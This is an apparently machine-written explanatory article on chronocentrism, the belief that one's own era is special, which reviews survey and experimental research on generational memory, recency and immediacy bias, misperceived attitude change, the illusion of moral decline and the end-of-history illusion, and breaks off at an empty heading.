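# Chronocentrism: the psychology of believing one's own era is special

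## What is chronocentrism?

Chronocentrism is "the belief that one's own times are paramount, that other periods pale in comparison". The sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word and described it this way in a February 1974 article for the journal *Futures*. In *Chronocentrism*, the economist Marc Bellemare (2011) explains it by analogy with ethnocentrism, replacing peoples with eras.

The belief matters because everyone has to judge how unusual the present is while living in it. Investors do this when they decide whether a boom will last, and governments do it when they plan for a new technology. Some evidence suggests that people overrate their own era, but there is also evidence that they treat real emergencies as ordinary days.

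Later writers tend to quote the journalist Tom Standage's definition instead of Fowles's. In *Techno-nerds in stove-pipe hats* (1998), Standage compared the excitement over the internet with the Victorian excitement over the electric telegraph. His book on the same subject, *The Victorian Internet*, contains the phrase "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history". Fowles ranks periods and puts the present at the top, while Standage's "cusp" adds that history is about to turn and that people now alive are at the turning point. His "egotism" also implies a motive, vanity, though a person could overrate the present simply out of ignorance of the past. Standage's own word in the book is "chronocentricity", which an open textbook, ROTEL's *Impacts of the Telegraph*, defines more loosely as the belief that one's era is unprecedented and unique.

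### Neighbouring ideas

One related term is chronological snobbery, coined by C. S. Lewis and his friend Owen Barfield for the assumption that an idea must be wrong because it has gone out of date. *Chronological Snobbery*, an essay sympathetic to Barfield, describes a physicist who told a university audience of about five hundred that only three hundred years ago people believed the world was flat. The audience laughed knowingly, though educated people of that period did not believe this. Such an audience looks down on the past, but it need not think that anything important is happening now.

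Historical presentism is the habit of reading present-day ideas and standards into the past. John Michael Greer uses "chronocentrism" to mean this in *The Embarrassments of Chronocentrism* (Resilience, 2017), where he criticizes people who insist that earlier generations should have sorted their politics into today's categories. One of his examples is the early American movement for popular democracy, whose reforms abolished property requirements for white voters and, in many states, also took the vote away from free black men. The example illustrates well how presentism goes wrong, but it has little to do with whether the present is important.

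The term closest to chronocentrism is epochalism, the name Evgeny Morozov, a critic of internet culture, gave to the belief that one lives in truly exceptional times. Other writers use it for the stronger idea that the present has broken so completely with the past that the old rules no longer apply. Morozov thinks pessimists are as prone to epochalism as enthusiasts, since their warnings matter only if the thing they warn about is new. He cites Andrew Keen, who called the growth of social media "the most wrenching cultural transformation since the Industrial Revolution." Morozov says Keen gave little evidence for this claim, though that does not show the claim is wrong.

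Popular usage is looser still. A blog post in The Jerusalem Post applies "chronocentrism" to people who long for the good old days, on the grounds that they think their own troubles are the worst anyone has ever faced. This extension is sensible, because being terrible is one way for an era to be special. But the post also applies the word to people who imagine that life has always been as it is now, which is nearly the opposite belief, because they don't see the present as special.

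### Best, fastest, most consequential

Even in the narrow sense, calling the present "more important" can mean that it is the best time to be alive, the time of fastest change, or the most consequential time, whose events will most affect the future. Writers on the subject often conflate these claims. In *Do We Live in a Time of Unprecedented Change?*, an extract from a 2001 book, the business writer Hoover warns against considering one's era "the most important or most dynamic time ever", as if the two were one mistake.

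Hoover's own figures help to distinguish the best time from the fastest-changing one. Between 1920 and 1930, the share of American households with a car rose from 26 to 60 percent. Electric light went from 35 to 68 percent, indoor toilets from 20 to 51, and radio from zero to 46. By 1990, at least 84 percent of households had each of these things, and nearly all had electric light, an indoor toilet and a radio. Households were much better supplied in 1990, but these particular goods spread faster in the 1920s. Hoover also uses the table to cast doubt on the common view that 1980 to 2000 saw the greatest change in history. The table does not quite support this, because he chose goods that happened to be spreading in the 1920s and gives no matching figures for the personal computers, video recorders and cable television that he credits to the later period.

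Fast change can also have little lasting effect. The video cassette recorder, which is on Hoover's list of great recent innovations, spread quickly, but within a generation people were throwing the machines away. They had changed how families watched films, but it is hard to argue that they changed much else.

A consequential time need not be pleasant or bring rapid change. Few two-week periods have had higher stakes than the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Yet household technology barely changed that month, and nobody would call those two weeks the best in history.

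Different claims about the present need different evidence. Falling child mortality supports the claim that the present is a good time to be alive, but it does not show whether the present is a turning point. A steep adoption curve supports only a claim about the speed of change. Much of the argument over chronocentrism confuses these claims. One side proves that change is rapid, and the other replies that people have always thought their era important.

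### When an opinion becomes a bias

Someone who calls the present century the most consequential in history may be right, since some century has to be. Bias, however, is a property of a set of judgements, which is biased when the judgements depart from a benchmark mostly in the same direction. If half of all people overrated their era and half underrated it by as much, their judgements would be inaccurate but not biased.

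*Chronocentrism and British criminology* (Rock, 2005) uses the word in yet another sense, for scholars' neglect of their own field's past. Rock combined a citation study with observations from British criminologists and found that they tend to ignore writings more than about fifteen years old. The pattern is systematic and measurable, but citation counts cannot show whether it is a bias. That depends on how much of the older work deserves attention. If a field's findings really did become outdated within fifteen years, neglecting older work would not be a fault.

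Simple logic provides only a weak test of beliefs about eras. At most one century can be the most consequential of all, so if people in ten successive centuries each claimed the title for their own, at least nine of the ten would be wrong, even if we couldn't tell which. But this argument fails if each century claims only to be the most consequential so far, because a record can be broken repeatedly. If an economy grows by 3 percent every year, it adds 3 in a year when its output is 100, and 6 when its output has doubled to 200, a little under 24 years later. Every generation in that economy can truthfully report the largest yearly increase ever seen, although the rate of growth never changes. Many successive generations might therefore have been right to say that things had never moved so fast.

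The most obvious source of data for a better benchmark is the judgement of later historians. Researchers can take what people said about an event at the time and check whether historians still think it important decades later. This is slow, and historians are influenced by their own era too. Greer's essay in Resilience recalls the "Whig" historians, who wrote as though the past should be judged by how well it matched the Liberal Party's programme at the time they were writing. A contemporary's judgement is therefore not necessarily wrong because later historians disagree with it.

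Repeated surveys avoid this difficulty because they don't require a correct answer. Researchers ask people of different ages, or the public in different decades, which events mattered most. If the answers vary with the respondent's year of birth even though the older events are the same, something besides the events is affecting the answers. Researchers cannot tell from such a survey which age group is right, or whether any of them is.

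Growth data are the natural check on claims about the speed of change. Output, population and the spread of household goods can all be measured, and the records go back a long way. But the analyst must choose what to measure, as Hoover did, and that choice can determine the result.

Forecasts are useful because forecasters commit themselves before the outcome is known. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, reviews the work of futurists and finds opposite kinds of error. As divorce rose from the 1960s on, several futurists predicted the end of marriage, but marriage rates have been stable since the 1990s, at half their former level. According to the same review, no futurist foresaw the part women would come to play in the labour force. Scoring forecasts needs care, because a forecaster who predicted a "steep decline" in marriage would have earned credit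 and one who predicted "the end" would not, although both had noticed the same trend.

None of these benchmarks measures importance directly, because that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and there is no record of the latter. The telegraph lines in British India can be counted, but their effect is harder to establish. ROTEL credits the telegraph with helping Britain put down the rebellion of 1857, but says only that the British were "likely" more successful than they would have been without it, and a stronger claim would be hard to support. The problem is worse for October 1962, because that month was important mostly for a war that did not happen. Recent events are also hard to judge because most of their consequences have not arrived yet. Even when they have, people still have to decide how to weigh a new religion against a new source of energy,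 which is a question about values as much as about history.

### False alarms and misses

The errors run in opposite directions, as a smoke alarm illustrates. Suppose someone cooks on 1,000 evenings and a fire starts in the kitchen on 10 of them. The base rate of fire, which is how often it occurs across all comparable cases, is 1 percent. If the alarm sounds on 9 of the 10 evenings with a fire, the evening it stays silent is a miss. If burnt toast also sets it off on 99 of the 990 evenings without a fire, each of those is a false alarm.

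The alarm therefore sounds on 90 percent of evenings with a fire and on 10 percent of evenings without one. The first figure is nine times the second, and nine is the likelihood ratio of the sound: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To find out what the sound is worth, multiply the odds of fire before hearing it by this ratio:

1 to 99 × 9 = 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

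The alarm goes off on 108 evenings, and there is a fire on 9 of them, or about one in twelve. So the person upstairs should think it is probably toast, but go down and look anyway. An alarm that went off every evening would have a likelihood ratio of one, so the household would learn nothing from it, even though the kitchen would still be on fire on 10 evenings in 1,000.

When people judge whether an era or event is special, a false alarm is judging an ordinary one special, and a miss is judging a special one ordinary. Being quicker to call things special usually means fewer misses but more false alarms, so it matters how much harm each error does. In 2011, when the world's population reached seven billion, commentators announced that the old rules no longer applied and that an age of starvation was about to begin. Bellemare replied that people had always developed the technology to feed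 themselves, which was in effect an appeal to the base rate. He then asked how confident anyone would have to be that this time was different before restricting how many children people may have. That is the right question to ask about a false alarm, but a complete answer would also need to consider the harm of a miss, which he leaves out.

### Two claims about the present

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The hinge of history hypothesis is that the present is among the most influential times ever for the long-run future, and the philosopher William MacAskill has argued against it. Neither idea implies the other. AI might transform society when nobody has much power over how it does so, and the present might be unusually influential for another reason, such as nuclear weapons.

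## Which events do people think matter most in history?

In 1985, interviewers telephoned 1,410 American adults and asked them to name, without a list to choose from, one or two national or world events or changes since about 1930 that seemed especially important. Schuman and Scott (1989), in *Generations and Collective Memories*, compared the answers by birth cohort (people born within a few years of one another). Different cohorts tended to name different events, especially ones from their own adolescence and early adulthood.

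For many events, Schuman and his later co-authors found that people who had been young at the time were the most likely to name the event, while those born earlier or later were less likely to. A simple preference for recent events would not explain this pattern, because it would lead old and young alike to name the latest ones. The critical years hypothesis is that public events leave their strongest lasting impression on people who experience them between the ages of roughly 10 and 30.

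In *The Conversion of Generational Effects into Collective Memories*, Schuman and Corning (2016) explain the peak by what people can compare an event with. Children under ten know little of the world beyond their family and neighbourhood, so they barely notice a distant war or assassination. Teenagers notice it, and because it is usually their first such event, they judge later ones against it. People of fifty have already lived through events that seem at least as large. People born afterwards learn about it at school or from television, already knowing how it ended.

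The Vietnam War illustrates the curve. In eight American surveys between 1985 and 2010, people born from 1946 to 1950 were the most likely to name the war. They were 18 to 22 in 1968, when the fighting was at its height. The same cohorts still named it most often in 2015, when they were in their sixties. *Cohorts, Chronology, and Collective Memories* (Schuman and Rodgers, 2004) found that even Americans born after the war named it more often than those who were 30 or older during it. Following the war on the news as an adult evidently did not make it seem especially important.

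Schuman and Rodgers measured the effect for several events with an odds ratio. This is the odds of naming an event among people who were aged 12 to 29 when it happened, divided by the odds among everyone else. A ratio of one would mean that age at the time made no difference. They adjusted the ratios for education, gender and race.

| Event | Odds ratio, 1985 survey | Odds ratio, 2000 survey |
|---|---|---|
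| Vietnam War | 3.61 | 2.10 |
| Kennedy assassination | 3.06 | 2.42 |
| Great Depression | 2.82 | 1.30 (could be chance) |
| World War II | 2.41 | 1.96 |
| 1991 Gulf War | – | 2.99 |
| End of communism | – | 1.58 |

These effects are large for a survey, but other factors also influenced the answers. Education mattered more than age for World War II. In both years, respondents with the most schooling were about four times as likely to name the war as those who had not finished high school.

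### Predicting who would remember September 11

The most demanding test of an explanation is a prediction made before the data come in, because it is easy to find a reason for a curve after seeing it. Between November 2001 and January 2002, 47 percent of an American sample named the September 11 attack. Schuman and Rodgers predicted that it would "stick" most completely among people who were adolescents or young adults at the time. They also thought it quite possible that people well past their twenties in 2001 would soon name it much less often. Testing this took years, because even the oldest of the children who were under ten in 2001 could not enter an adult sample until about 2010.

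Schuman and Corning surveyed a national sample of 491 adults in early 2015. Among respondents who had been 10 to 30 in 2001, 36 percent named the September 11 attacks, compared with 17 percent of older respondents and 20 percent of younger ones.

The gap between the middle group and the older one is very unlikely to be chance (p < .001). The comparison with younger people is much weaker because there were only 35 of them, so 20 percent is just seven people. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056). The survey therefore gives good evidence that people can be too old for an event to become a lasting landmark, but only suggestive evidence that they can be too young.

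Another concern is that only 7 percent of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, compared with 74 percent in 1985. Schuman and Corning reply that a low response rate does not necessarily bias results, and is least likely to when a study examines how two things are related rather than how common one of them is. This is reasonable, but the results could still be biased if the people who agreed to an interview were unusual in different ways at different ages.

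The prediction was also less bold than it first appears. Another national survey was under way when the attack took place, and its interviews over the following months already showed younger people naming the attack more often than older people did. Schuman and Rodgers had seen a similar gap in their own data. They correctly predicted that the gap would last through the Iraq War, a financial crisis and the rise of ISIS, any of which might have taken the attack's place.

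### Results from other countries

The same question has produced similar curves outside the United States. *Collective Memories of Germans and Japanese About the Past Half-century* (Schuman, Akiyama and Knäuper, 1998) reports answers to versions of it from 728 West Germans and 843 residents of the Yokohama area, surveyed in early 1991. One hundred of the Germans mentioned either the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961 or its fall in 1989, but not both. Of these 100, 89 percent of those who had been 10 to 19 when the Wall went up mentioned its building, while 73 percent of those aged 18 to 29 in 1991, who had been young when it came down, mentioned its fall. Both percentages are based on small numbers of people.

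In Yokohama, the people most likely to name the 1973 oil shock as an important event were around 42, and had been about 24 when Arab states cut the supply. Older residents had lived through the same shortages but seldom named them. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period* brings together nine American surveys and data from six other countries, and concludes that the evidence largely supports the hypothesis that people tend to recall events from their youth. The evidence was mixed on whether such memories shape attitudes towards later wars, in this case the Gulf War and the invasion of Iraq.

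Some events do not fit the expected ages. Americans who were five to nine in 1963 named Kennedy's assassination more often than the hypothesis predicts. Schuman and Corning suggest that many of them heard the news at school from visibly shocked teachers. Lithuanians of widely varying ages named their country's recovery of independence in 1990 and 1991, probably because it changed daily life for nearly everyone. In *Generations and Collective Memory*, Corning and Schuman generalize this exception, arguing that epochal events such as revolutions can override the effect of age.

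These explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results. If every failure can be explained away like this, the hypothesis predicts nothing, and Schuman and Corning acknowledge that such explanations leave it uncertain. Their firmest claim covers only sudden, dramatic and well-defined events that a large population experiences without being personally involved.

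### Recall or judgement?

Other researchers have found the effect less often. Méndez Casas, Cavalli and colleagues (2023), in *Collective memory and social representations of history in Americas, Europe and Palestine*, reanalysed surveys of 7,977 adults in nine countries and found a generational effect for 24 of 100 historical events, more than would be likely by chance. Their samples were not random, and their question was different. It asked respondents which events in their own lifetimes had struck them most, so they could not name earlier ones.

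A Dutch study, *On the relation between age and the importance attached to historical events* (2018), reports "only limited evidence" for the hypothesis. It used the immigrant panel of a long-running internet survey and asked both open questions and closed ones, in which respondents judged events the researchers supplied. Immigrants may be an especially hard group to test the hypothesis on, because some will have spent their critical years in a country with different landmark events. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the American curves apply everywhere.

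The difference between open and closed questions may account for part of the disagreement. To answer an open question, people have to think of events and then decide which are important. A closed question largely removes the first step. In an unpublished American survey that Schuman and colleagues mention in a footnote, people chose from a comprehensive list, and their choices were no longer related to their birth cohort. If that result is typical, the critical years affect which events come to mind much more than they affect considered judgement. A woman of sixty-five who names Vietnam unprompted might, if shown a list, give World War II the same rank as her grandson does.

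A 1986 experiment shows how much the form of a question can affect the answers. Researchers asked half of a national sample the open question and asked the other half to choose among World War II, space exploration, the Kennedy assassination, the Vietnam War and the invention of the computer. Only 1.4 percent named the computer in response to the open question, but 29.9 percent chose it from the list, more than chose any other item. Respondents to an earlier survey had readily said that children would need to learn about computers to find work. People apparently thought the computer was important but did not think of it as an event. By 2000, nearly 10 percent named computers or the internet without prompting, but the figure fell to about 5 percent after September 11.

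Open surveys can therefore badly underrate a gradual technological change. The other four events ranked in broadly the same order on both forms, so recall was not unreliable for everything. But a list may not remove the effect of age, because younger respondents were more likely than older ones to choose the computer even when it was listed.

The word "important" is ambiguous too. Two-thirds of West Germans aged 55 and over who named World War II gave a personal reason, such as the loss of a brother or an arm. Only 7 of the 728 Germans mentioned the murder of the Jews, and only 20 of the 843 Japanese respondents mentioned the atomic bombs. Many of the others were evidently reporting what the war had done to them, so their answers don't mean they thought these events insignificant.

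### Surveys of world history

All of these surveys begin in the twentieth century, so they cannot show how people rank their own era against earlier ones. Surveys of world history come closer. In *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures*, Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues (2005) asked six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events and most influential people in world history. More than two-thirds of the answers were events or people from the past hundred years.

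Liu, Paez and colleagues (2009), in *Representing World History in the 21st Century*, repeated the exercise with university students in twelve more countries, including India, China, Russia, Brazil and East Timor. The students listed seven events they would teach in a world history seminar and the five people born in the last thousand years who they thought had had the most impact, good or bad. On average, 72 percent of the events and 78 percent of the people came from the past century, which is only a tenth of the period from which the students could choose people.

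These percentages may partly reflect the real importance of recent events. The twentieth century had far more people in it than the fourteenth, and its wars reached more of them, so an impartial historian might also choose many events from it. But it would be surprising if three-quarters of what matters in world history had happened within a lifetime or so of the survey. Students also have less excuse than the general public for forgetting earlier events, since many had recently studied history at school.

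The students' most frequent answers were World War II and Hitler, although the war had ended more than thirty years before the typical respondent was born. The method probably favours wars. Méndez Casas and colleagues cite a survey using a closed list in which people rated the industrial revolution as more important than many wars.

### Youth or the present

One experiment suggests that people associate important public events with youth even when they aren't recalling anything. The psychologists Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen asked 200 American adults to imagine an infant and guess how old that person would be when the most important public event of their lifetime took place. About 80 percent chose an age between 11 and 30, The New Republic reported. Those years make up only a quarter of an eighty-year life, and there is no obvious reason why the most important event should be more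 likely to happen then. Koppel and Berntsen call this expectation the youth bias.

Koppel notes that people expect most of the important events in a person's private life, such as marriage and having children, to happen in young adulthood, and he asked whether they expect the same of public events. If they do, someone answering an open survey question may think first of events from their own youth. However, some respondents may have read Koppel's question about an infant as asking which event would affect the infant most, and a war usually affects a 20-year-old more than an 80-year-old.

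Much of the evidence shows a preference for the years of one's youth, which is different from chronocentrism. The two are nearly impossible to separate in twenty-year-olds, whose youth is the present, but can be told apart in seventy-year-olds, whose youth was decades ago. The Yokohama survey took place around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Residents under 45 named that war almost as often as World War II, but people over 50 rarely named it, and about 90 percent of those in their seventies named World War II. If people favoured the present as such, the older residents should also have named the Gulf War often.

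A striking new event can make people less likely to name some past events as important and more likely to name others. The share of Americans who named the end of communism fell from 10.6 percent in the 2000 survey to 3.2 percent after September 11. Mentions of World War II rose from 19.7 to 28.2 percent, perhaps because commentators kept comparing the attack with Pearl Harbor. The effect can also fade. By 2015, even the age group most likely to name September 11 did so less often than the whole public had in the first months after the attack.

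We should therefore expect people of different ages to disagree about the importance of a new event even when they know the same facts. In the months after September 11, Americans born before 1938 named World War II at least as often as the attack, while those in their teens and twenties named the attack far more often. The younger group had less to compare the attack with, which made them more likely to overestimate its importance. The older group had more experience of how such events turn out, but someone who compares events with a world war may judge almost all later ones minor, including some that are not.

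The surveys also suggest that people of different ages should disagree least about unprecedented events. Respondents' age made no difference to how often they named the 1969 moon landing, and Schuman and Rodgers suspect that this is because the event was entirely new even to the oldest of them. Another war, by contrast, will look smaller to people who remember the last one.

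## Does recent change look larger than it is?

Hardly anyone who compares how much society changed in the past ten years and between 1955 and 1965 has a measure of change for both decades, so most people think of examples instead. They recall examples from the past ten years more easily and soon run out of examples from 1955 to 1965. Anyone who judges the amount of change by how easily examples come to mind will pick the recent decade, even if society changed equally in both.

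When people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, they are using what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. It often works, because common things are usually easier to recall. It fails when something else, such as recency, makes the examples easy to recall. People remember last month's argument over a new law in detail, but they know a law of 1960 as a line in a history book, if they know it at all. News coverage widens the gap, since newspapers report what happened yesterday and return to 1960 mainly on anniversaries. The result can be recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight than their importance warrants. However, events from people's critical years can come to mind more readily than later ones.

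*Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception* (Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven, 2020) came close to testing whether things that are easy to recall also seem more important. The researchers showed participants images of several environmental risks and repeatedly drew their attention to some of them. Participants then judged those risks more severe, more frightening and higher in priority than the others, apparently only because they had paid more attention to them.

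### Immediacy bias

*Immediacy bias in emotion perception* (Van Boven, White and Huber, 2009) describes five experiments on the tendency to perceive a current emotion as more intense than an earlier one. In the first two, participants looked at pictures two seconds apart. In the next two they watched films, and in the last they read descriptions of terrorist threats, with 20 minutes between items. The bias appeared with all three kinds of material, but not with neutral pictures.

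The terrorism experiment comes closest to testing a judgement about the world. Participants read US government travel advisories about Bali and Kenya, according to ASIS (2010), an association of security professionals. Most rated whichever place they had read about last as the greater threat, whether or not the facts supported this. A day later, the reading order no longer made a difference.

The researchers suggest that a current emotion catches attention more readily than an earlier one, and that people have more information about it. Their results give some support to both ideas. An earlier emotion seemed weaker in retrospect only when a new one followed it. When the researchers reminded participants that people naturally forget information about their emotions, participants rated their earlier emotions as more intense and the bias shrank.

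People also misremember their feelings about real events. A month after the American presidential elections of 2008 and 2012, participants in *Forgetting Feelings* underestimated how strongly they had felt about the result but overestimated the intensity of their general mood at the time.

Immediacy bias can affect how people give money. In an experiment that the University of Colorado Boulder (2011) describes, participants watched four short films about humanitarian crises and divided $100 among the crises. Those who decided after seeing all four films gave a disproportionate amount to the last crisis shown. *Whom to help?* (Huber, Van Boven and colleagues, 2011) reports that those who decided after each film gave disproportionately to the crisis they had just seen. In further experiments, the bias led people to help with less deadly crises, and it appeared even when researchers had warned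 them about emotional manipulation.

The bias faded with time in these experiments too. An effect that wears off within a day cannot by itself make people think a whole decade is momentous. It might if fresh news renewed it every day, but these experiments did not test that.

### Shifts in public opinion

Public opinion allows a firmer test, because pollsters recorded it at the time. Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, compared those records with Americans' beliefs about how opinion had changed. They asked 150 people to name topics on which American opinion had changed over the past 50 years, then found 51 survey questions on such topics that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. Each of 943 people in a nationally representative sample saw 20 of these questions and estimated how the public had answered in the earliest and latest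 years on record.

On average, participants overestimated the change on 29 of the 51 questions, underestimated it on 10, got its direction wrong on 10 and were right on 2. They knew that more Americans say they would vote for a woman for president than in 1978, but greatly overestimated the increase. They believed that support for limiting immigration had risen from about 42 to 56 percent, when it had fallen to 35. Mastroianni and Dana also counted milder mistakes as errors of direction, such as when participants saw a change where there had been none, or saw none where there had been one, as Mastroianni explains in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*.

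The choice of topics probably raised the number of overestimates. People had nominated the topics as areas of change, so issues on which nobody suspected a change had little chance of being included. An average error of only a few percentage points can also count as a bias in this test, because about 370 people answered each question.

Poor memory does not seem to be the main cause, because older participants were as biased as younger ones, however far back the question went. In a second study, Mastroianni and Dana found that people overestimated how far attitudes had moved in a liberal direction, especially on questions they thought distinguished liberals from conservatives. They also slightly underestimated how liberal present attitudes are, so the exaggeration must have come from imagining the past as more conservative than it was.

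Striking events can also mislead people about how attitudes are changing. Mastroianni suggests that Donald Trump's election made people think the country had turned against immigrants, although attitudes towards immigrants had improved during his campaign. Mastroianni also cites Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck's survey of Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in 2015. Respondents' own support did not change, but they thought other people's had risen.

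Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, dispute the conclusion that the public has little idea how attitudes have changed. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data along with two similar American datasets, covering 2,236 people in all. In each dataset, the average perceived change correlated with the actual change at 0.71 or 0.72 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Of the participants who guessed that an attitude had changed at all, 70 percent got the direction right, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. More than nine in ten participants tended to give higher estimates for attitudes that had risen more.

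People can evidently tell fast-changing attitudes from slow-changing ones, but a correlation cannot show that they judge the size of the changes correctly. If three attitudes shifted by 2, 5 and 10 percentage points and someone guessed 4, 10 and 20, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although every guess was double the true change. Vartanova and colleagues accept that people lack a pollster's precision, and their analysis does not remove the 29 overestimates. They are right that "little idea" was too harsh. But for chronocentrism, it matters whether people exaggerate the size of a change, and they did on most of these questions.

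The exception is the very fastest changes, which people tend to underestimate. Vartanova and colleagues give the example of attitudes to gay marriage, and Mastroianni and Dana found the same for interracial marriage. In 1990, between 40 and 50 percent of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. That figure has since fallen below 10 percent, a larger drop than participants thought. People would produce this pattern if they knew roughly which attitudes had changed but pulled their guesses towards a middling figure, because they would then overestimate ordinary changes and underestimate very large ones.

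### The perceived decline of morality

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey items about whether other people's morality had changed, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. A majority reported decline on 84 percent of the items, and the year of the survey made no detectable difference. In 59 other countries, the figure was 86 percent.

If all these people had been right about moral decline, descriptions of the present should have become steadily worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered 107 survey questions about current morality that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years, such as whether respondents had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. The answers barely changed, with the survey year explaining less than 0.3 percent of the variation on average, so the two conclude that the decline is probably an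 illusion.

"The illusion of moral decline" (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) attributes the belief that people are becoming less moral to two biases. People pay more attention to bad news about others than to good news, and the media supply plenty of it, so strangers today look bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it seemed at the time. If so, the illusion should weaken when people have mostly good information about others or no memories of the earlier period.

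In one test of this, 283 Americans said that people in general had become less kind and honest since 2005, but that the individuals they had known throughout had improved. The contrast is fragile, because the general decline was no longer significant when the researchers put back participants they had excluded, most of them for failing attention checks. In another test, 387 Americans used a seven-point scale to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times:

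| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was about 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants apparently believed that the decline began around the time they were born. Their ages ranged from the late teens to the sixties, so they cannot all have been right about when a single decline began.

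Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that these tests do not prove their explanation. In *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, Protzko and Schooler (2022) attribute the related complaint that young people are getting worse to a different memory error. Well-read adults, for example, wrongly remember the children of their youth as well read, so today's children seem worse by comparison. Adults high in a negative trait such as narcissism believed less strongly that the young were getting worse, as this explanation predicts.

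*Bad to worse?* (2026), a post on the survey-research blog Just the Social Facts, also questions the statistics, noting that the 177 American items include over 70 different questions. If pollsters asked milder questions in later years, growing pessimism could go unnoticed. Answers to one frequently repeated question, about satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics, became clearly more negative, while answers to another, about whether moral values were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend. This undermines the claim that Americans have complained at a constant rate, but not the finding that they were already complaining decades ago.

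Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* raises a more serious objection to the evidence that morality has stayed the same. Most of the repeated surveys cover only about 2000 to 2015, which may be too short a period to reveal a slow decline. One of the few longer series shows the share of Americans who find others trustworthy falling from about 45 to 30 percent in roughly 50 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert's method classes this drop as negligible, and the survey year does explain only 0.8 percent of the variance in answers.

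That percentage is misleading, because people disagree so much about trust in any given year. If the share falls steadily from 0.45 to 0.30, the variance due to the year is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The variance of individual yes-or-no answers, at the average share of 0.375, is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The year therefore explains:

0.0019 ÷ 0.234 ≈ 0.8 percent.

The share of people who trust others can fall by a third even when the year explains almost none of the variation in trust. Trust may have fallen because people heard more bad news about strangers, not because strangers behaved worse. But the fact that the year explains so little does not show that nothing changed.

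Astral Codex Ten also offers a rival explanation, that people judge later decades by the standards they learned as children. Someone born in 1940 who was taught that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage would be right to see a decline by that standard. This would explain why people say the decline began when they were born. It fits less well with ratings of kindness and honesty, whose meanings have probably changed less. But participants also rated how "good" people were, and changing standards could have affected those ratings.

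### From change to importance

In Mastroianni and Gilbert's 2020 survey, 698 Americans gave people an average rating of 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. The perceived fall was more than twice as large in the second decade (0.37) as in the first (0.15). Easier recall of recent events could explain this difference, but the pandemic may also have made people's behaviour in 2020 look unusually bad. Repeating the survey in a calmer year would help to separate these explanations.

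Even if the difference held up, it would show how much people think has changed, not how important they think their era is. To test beliefs about importance, researchers would need to ask people to rate whole periods, then compare the ratings a decade gets from people living through it with those it gets later. None of the researchers here did this, though it is reasonable to suspect that people who exaggerate recent change also exaggerate the importance of their own time.

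## Do people expect change to stop with the present?

How special the present looks depends partly on what people expect to come after it. The end-of-history illusion is the tendency to expect to change less in the future than one has in the past. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) named it in *The End of History Illusion* after surveying more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, some predicted their changes over the next ten, and some did both. At every age the researchers could analyse, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on. The researchers concluded that people treat the present as a "watershed moment", after which their character and tastes will stay much the same.

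This belief is about one's own life, and may or may not extend to one's era. It may also be reasonable, because personality becomes more stable with age. A woman of 28 who changed a great deal after 18 may be right to expect less change by 38.

To allow for this, Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions of people aged *a* with the recollections of people aged *a* + 10. For example, they compared what 18-year-olds expected to happen by 28 with what 28-year-olds remembered happening since 18. Both groups were describing the same ten years of life, so their answers should have matched on average if both were accurate and the generations did not differ much.

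### The original studies

In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a ten-item questionnaire on five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They measured change as the size of the difference between the two sets of answers, regardless of direction. People expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the previous ten, and the gap was about the same at all ages.

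In the second study, 2,717 people said how important ten values, such as success, security and hedonism, were to them. The gap was wider than for personality. It narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

In the third study, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. They then said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, or would be the same ten years later. The researchers chose these questions because the answers should be easy to remember. People are less likely to misremember who their best friend was than how extraverted they used to be. Again, people expected fewer changes than those ten years older recalled.

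In the last study, Quoidbach and colleagues looked for an effect on spending. Some of the 170 adults named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band of ten years ago and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average and the second $80. The researchers interpreted this as people overpaying by 61 percent for a chance to indulge a taste they might lose.

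In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, the psychology writer Jarrett (2013) objects that this comparison is unfair. People asked about a band they liked ten years ago know what became of it. It may have made bad albums since, or they may have seen it several times. People asked about a current favourite could still hope for better. A fairer test would ask the same people again ten years later.

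### Bad predictions or bad memories?

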